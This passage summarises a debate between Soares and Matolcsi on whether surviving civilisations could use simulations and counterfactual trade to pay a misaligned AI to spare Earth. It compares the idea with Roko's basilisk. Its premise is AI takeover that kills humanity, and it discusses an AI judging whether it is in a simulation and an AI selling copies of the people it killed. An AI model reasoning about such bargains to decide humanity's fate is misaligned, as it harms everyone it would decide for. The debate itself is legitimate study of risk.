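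Soares replied that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the probability at which a trade could no longer secure a star, not an estimate of our chances. He thinks 75 lucky events would very likely be enough to save our world if they could start 50 years ago, since different people would then be born. If our world is doomed, his best guess is that saving it now would take more than 75, but he holds this view loosely.

He also sees a conflict between how much the survivors care about us and how many of them there are. People in branches that split from ours recently would care about us in particular, but nearly all of them would have died for the same reasons we did. Branches that split off long ago contain more survivors, but these have many more lost civilisations to save, so their resources are spread more thinly. The trade could still work, because the burden on each successful world depends on the ratio of failed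 worlds to successful ones. If one distant world in a thousand succeeds and tries to save all the rest, it has to buy only 999 stars, one for each.

### Which AI to pay

The survivors also have to decide what to offer. Soares points out that the AIs in failed worlds won't all want paperclips. Some will want giant gold obelisks, and others things nobody has thought of.

Matolcsi thinks this variety makes no difference if the survivors can simulate how such AIs come about and reward each kind as often as it really occurs. If there are a million equally common kinds of AI, only a millionth of the rewards are in paperclips, but AIs that want paperclips also account for only a millionth of the spared planets. Each kind therefore gets the same return as it would if it were the only one, much as equally rare types did in Treutlein's model.

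Soares objected that the survivors can't draw from the true distribution. They would have to simulate worlds that *look* plausible, and few of these would match a real one. He compared the problem to a gas that started in one corner of a box and has since spread out. Describing a plausible arrangement of its particles is easy, but finding one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is very hard. Each extra bit of uncertainty halves the amount that reaches AIs like the real ones. Fifty extra bits would reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and Soares thought there could easily be a thousand. An AI with a better model of the true distribution could also recognise that its world was real and ignore the offer.

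Matolcsi sees no reason to think a young AI would know the true distribution better than an ancient civilisation with superintelligent help. If the AI can't tell a real history from a plausible fake, it has a reason to cooperate even if the survivors never simulate anything like it. He imagines two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. They know that one of them is in a simulation, but not which one. Each should give up a planet for a chance at ten.

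The two men discussed the terms of a bet on this question, but Soares conceded before they placed it. He now calls his argument about concentrating on real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect" and accepts that AIs should take the deal if they can't predict how the simulated AIs' values differ from those of real ones. The survivors could even wait for a real alien species to launch an AI, and then test that one. Another commenter thinks Soares conceded too much, because an ideal reasoner would expect most simulated worlds to be recognisably different from real ones. Soares agrees that it may be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence.

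He still thinks the simulations are an unnecessary complication. An AI might save copies of the people it killed and sell them to aliens it meets later, who could then revive them. Some buyers might be kind, but others would have purposes of their own, so he expects whatever future we got to be strange rather than pleasant.

### Competing offers

The human offer has rivals, just as the basilisk does. Soares suggests that an AI in some other failed world might offer two planets' worth of paperclips in return for one planet's worth of staples. A commenter adds that an AI that wins could run its own simulations and reward young AIs for pursuing their goals regardless of humans. Matolcsi replies that the reward takes most of the resources, not the simulation. An AI that values every planet equally won't give up several planets to gain one, whereas some humans would give up many to save the Earth.

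Most rival offers don't cancel the human one. An AI with a whole universe can spare one planet and still make staples on others. The offers conflict only if they concern the Earth, or if a rival offers the AI something in return for killing humans. Someone threatened by the basilisk has only one working life, so they have much less room to satisfy several agents.

Matolcsi admits that an AI might think of so many possible simulators with different goals that successful humans would no longer stand out. He considers this unlikely, because humans have an obvious reason to simulate their own history. Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans.

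They also disagree about whether the proposal contains a threat. Matolcsi says it doesn't, because he wants every AI to be glad that someone created it, even one that refuses the proposal. Soares thinks it could be a threat to an AI that cares only about the experiences of its copies, since the simulators would create many copies and treat them worse if they refused. Such an AI would have the same reason to ignore the simulators as people have to ignore the basilisk.

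### When a salient partner deserves extra weight

*Counterfactual trade* gives a reason to favour a partner who comes easily to mind. Trading with someone in a world where your positions were reversed would lead roughly to the rule that you should treat others as you would like to be treated. If each of you can easily imagine the other's situation, you can both be more confident that the other will cooperate. Changing places with someone from a very different community is harder for both of you to imagine, so the case for trade is weaker.

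For this to work, each side has to stand out to the other. Suppose two possible partners each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing. If they exist, the first has an even chance of considering you, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance. The first is then 500,000 times as likely to both exist and consider you.

Salience can also come from evidence that a partner exists. Matolcsi says his main reason for writing was to give a future AI evidence that civilisations like ours would make this offer. One person's intentions are weak but relevant evidence about what his descendants will do long afterwards. The AI would also know that humans had built it, which makes humans less arbitrary as partners than an agent picked from a list of possible minds.

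There is much less reason to give the basilisk extra weight. People think of it because the story is frightening and easy to repeat, and those qualities are almost no evidence of what a future AI will do. People couldn't predict the AI's behavior even if it could predict theirs perfectly.

The two requests also differ greatly in size. The basilisk demands years of work, so if its weight is one in a trillion, the punishment has to be a trillion times worse than the work to justify obeying. Matolcsi asks for one planet out of a universe, and survivors with billions of planets can make that worthwhile even if successful worlds are rare. An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish some limited task, would lose almost nothing by agreeing. But if sparing humanity delays a resource-hungry AI by a year, the table shows that the survivors can't offer enough to make up for the delay once successful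 worlds are as rare as one in a billion.
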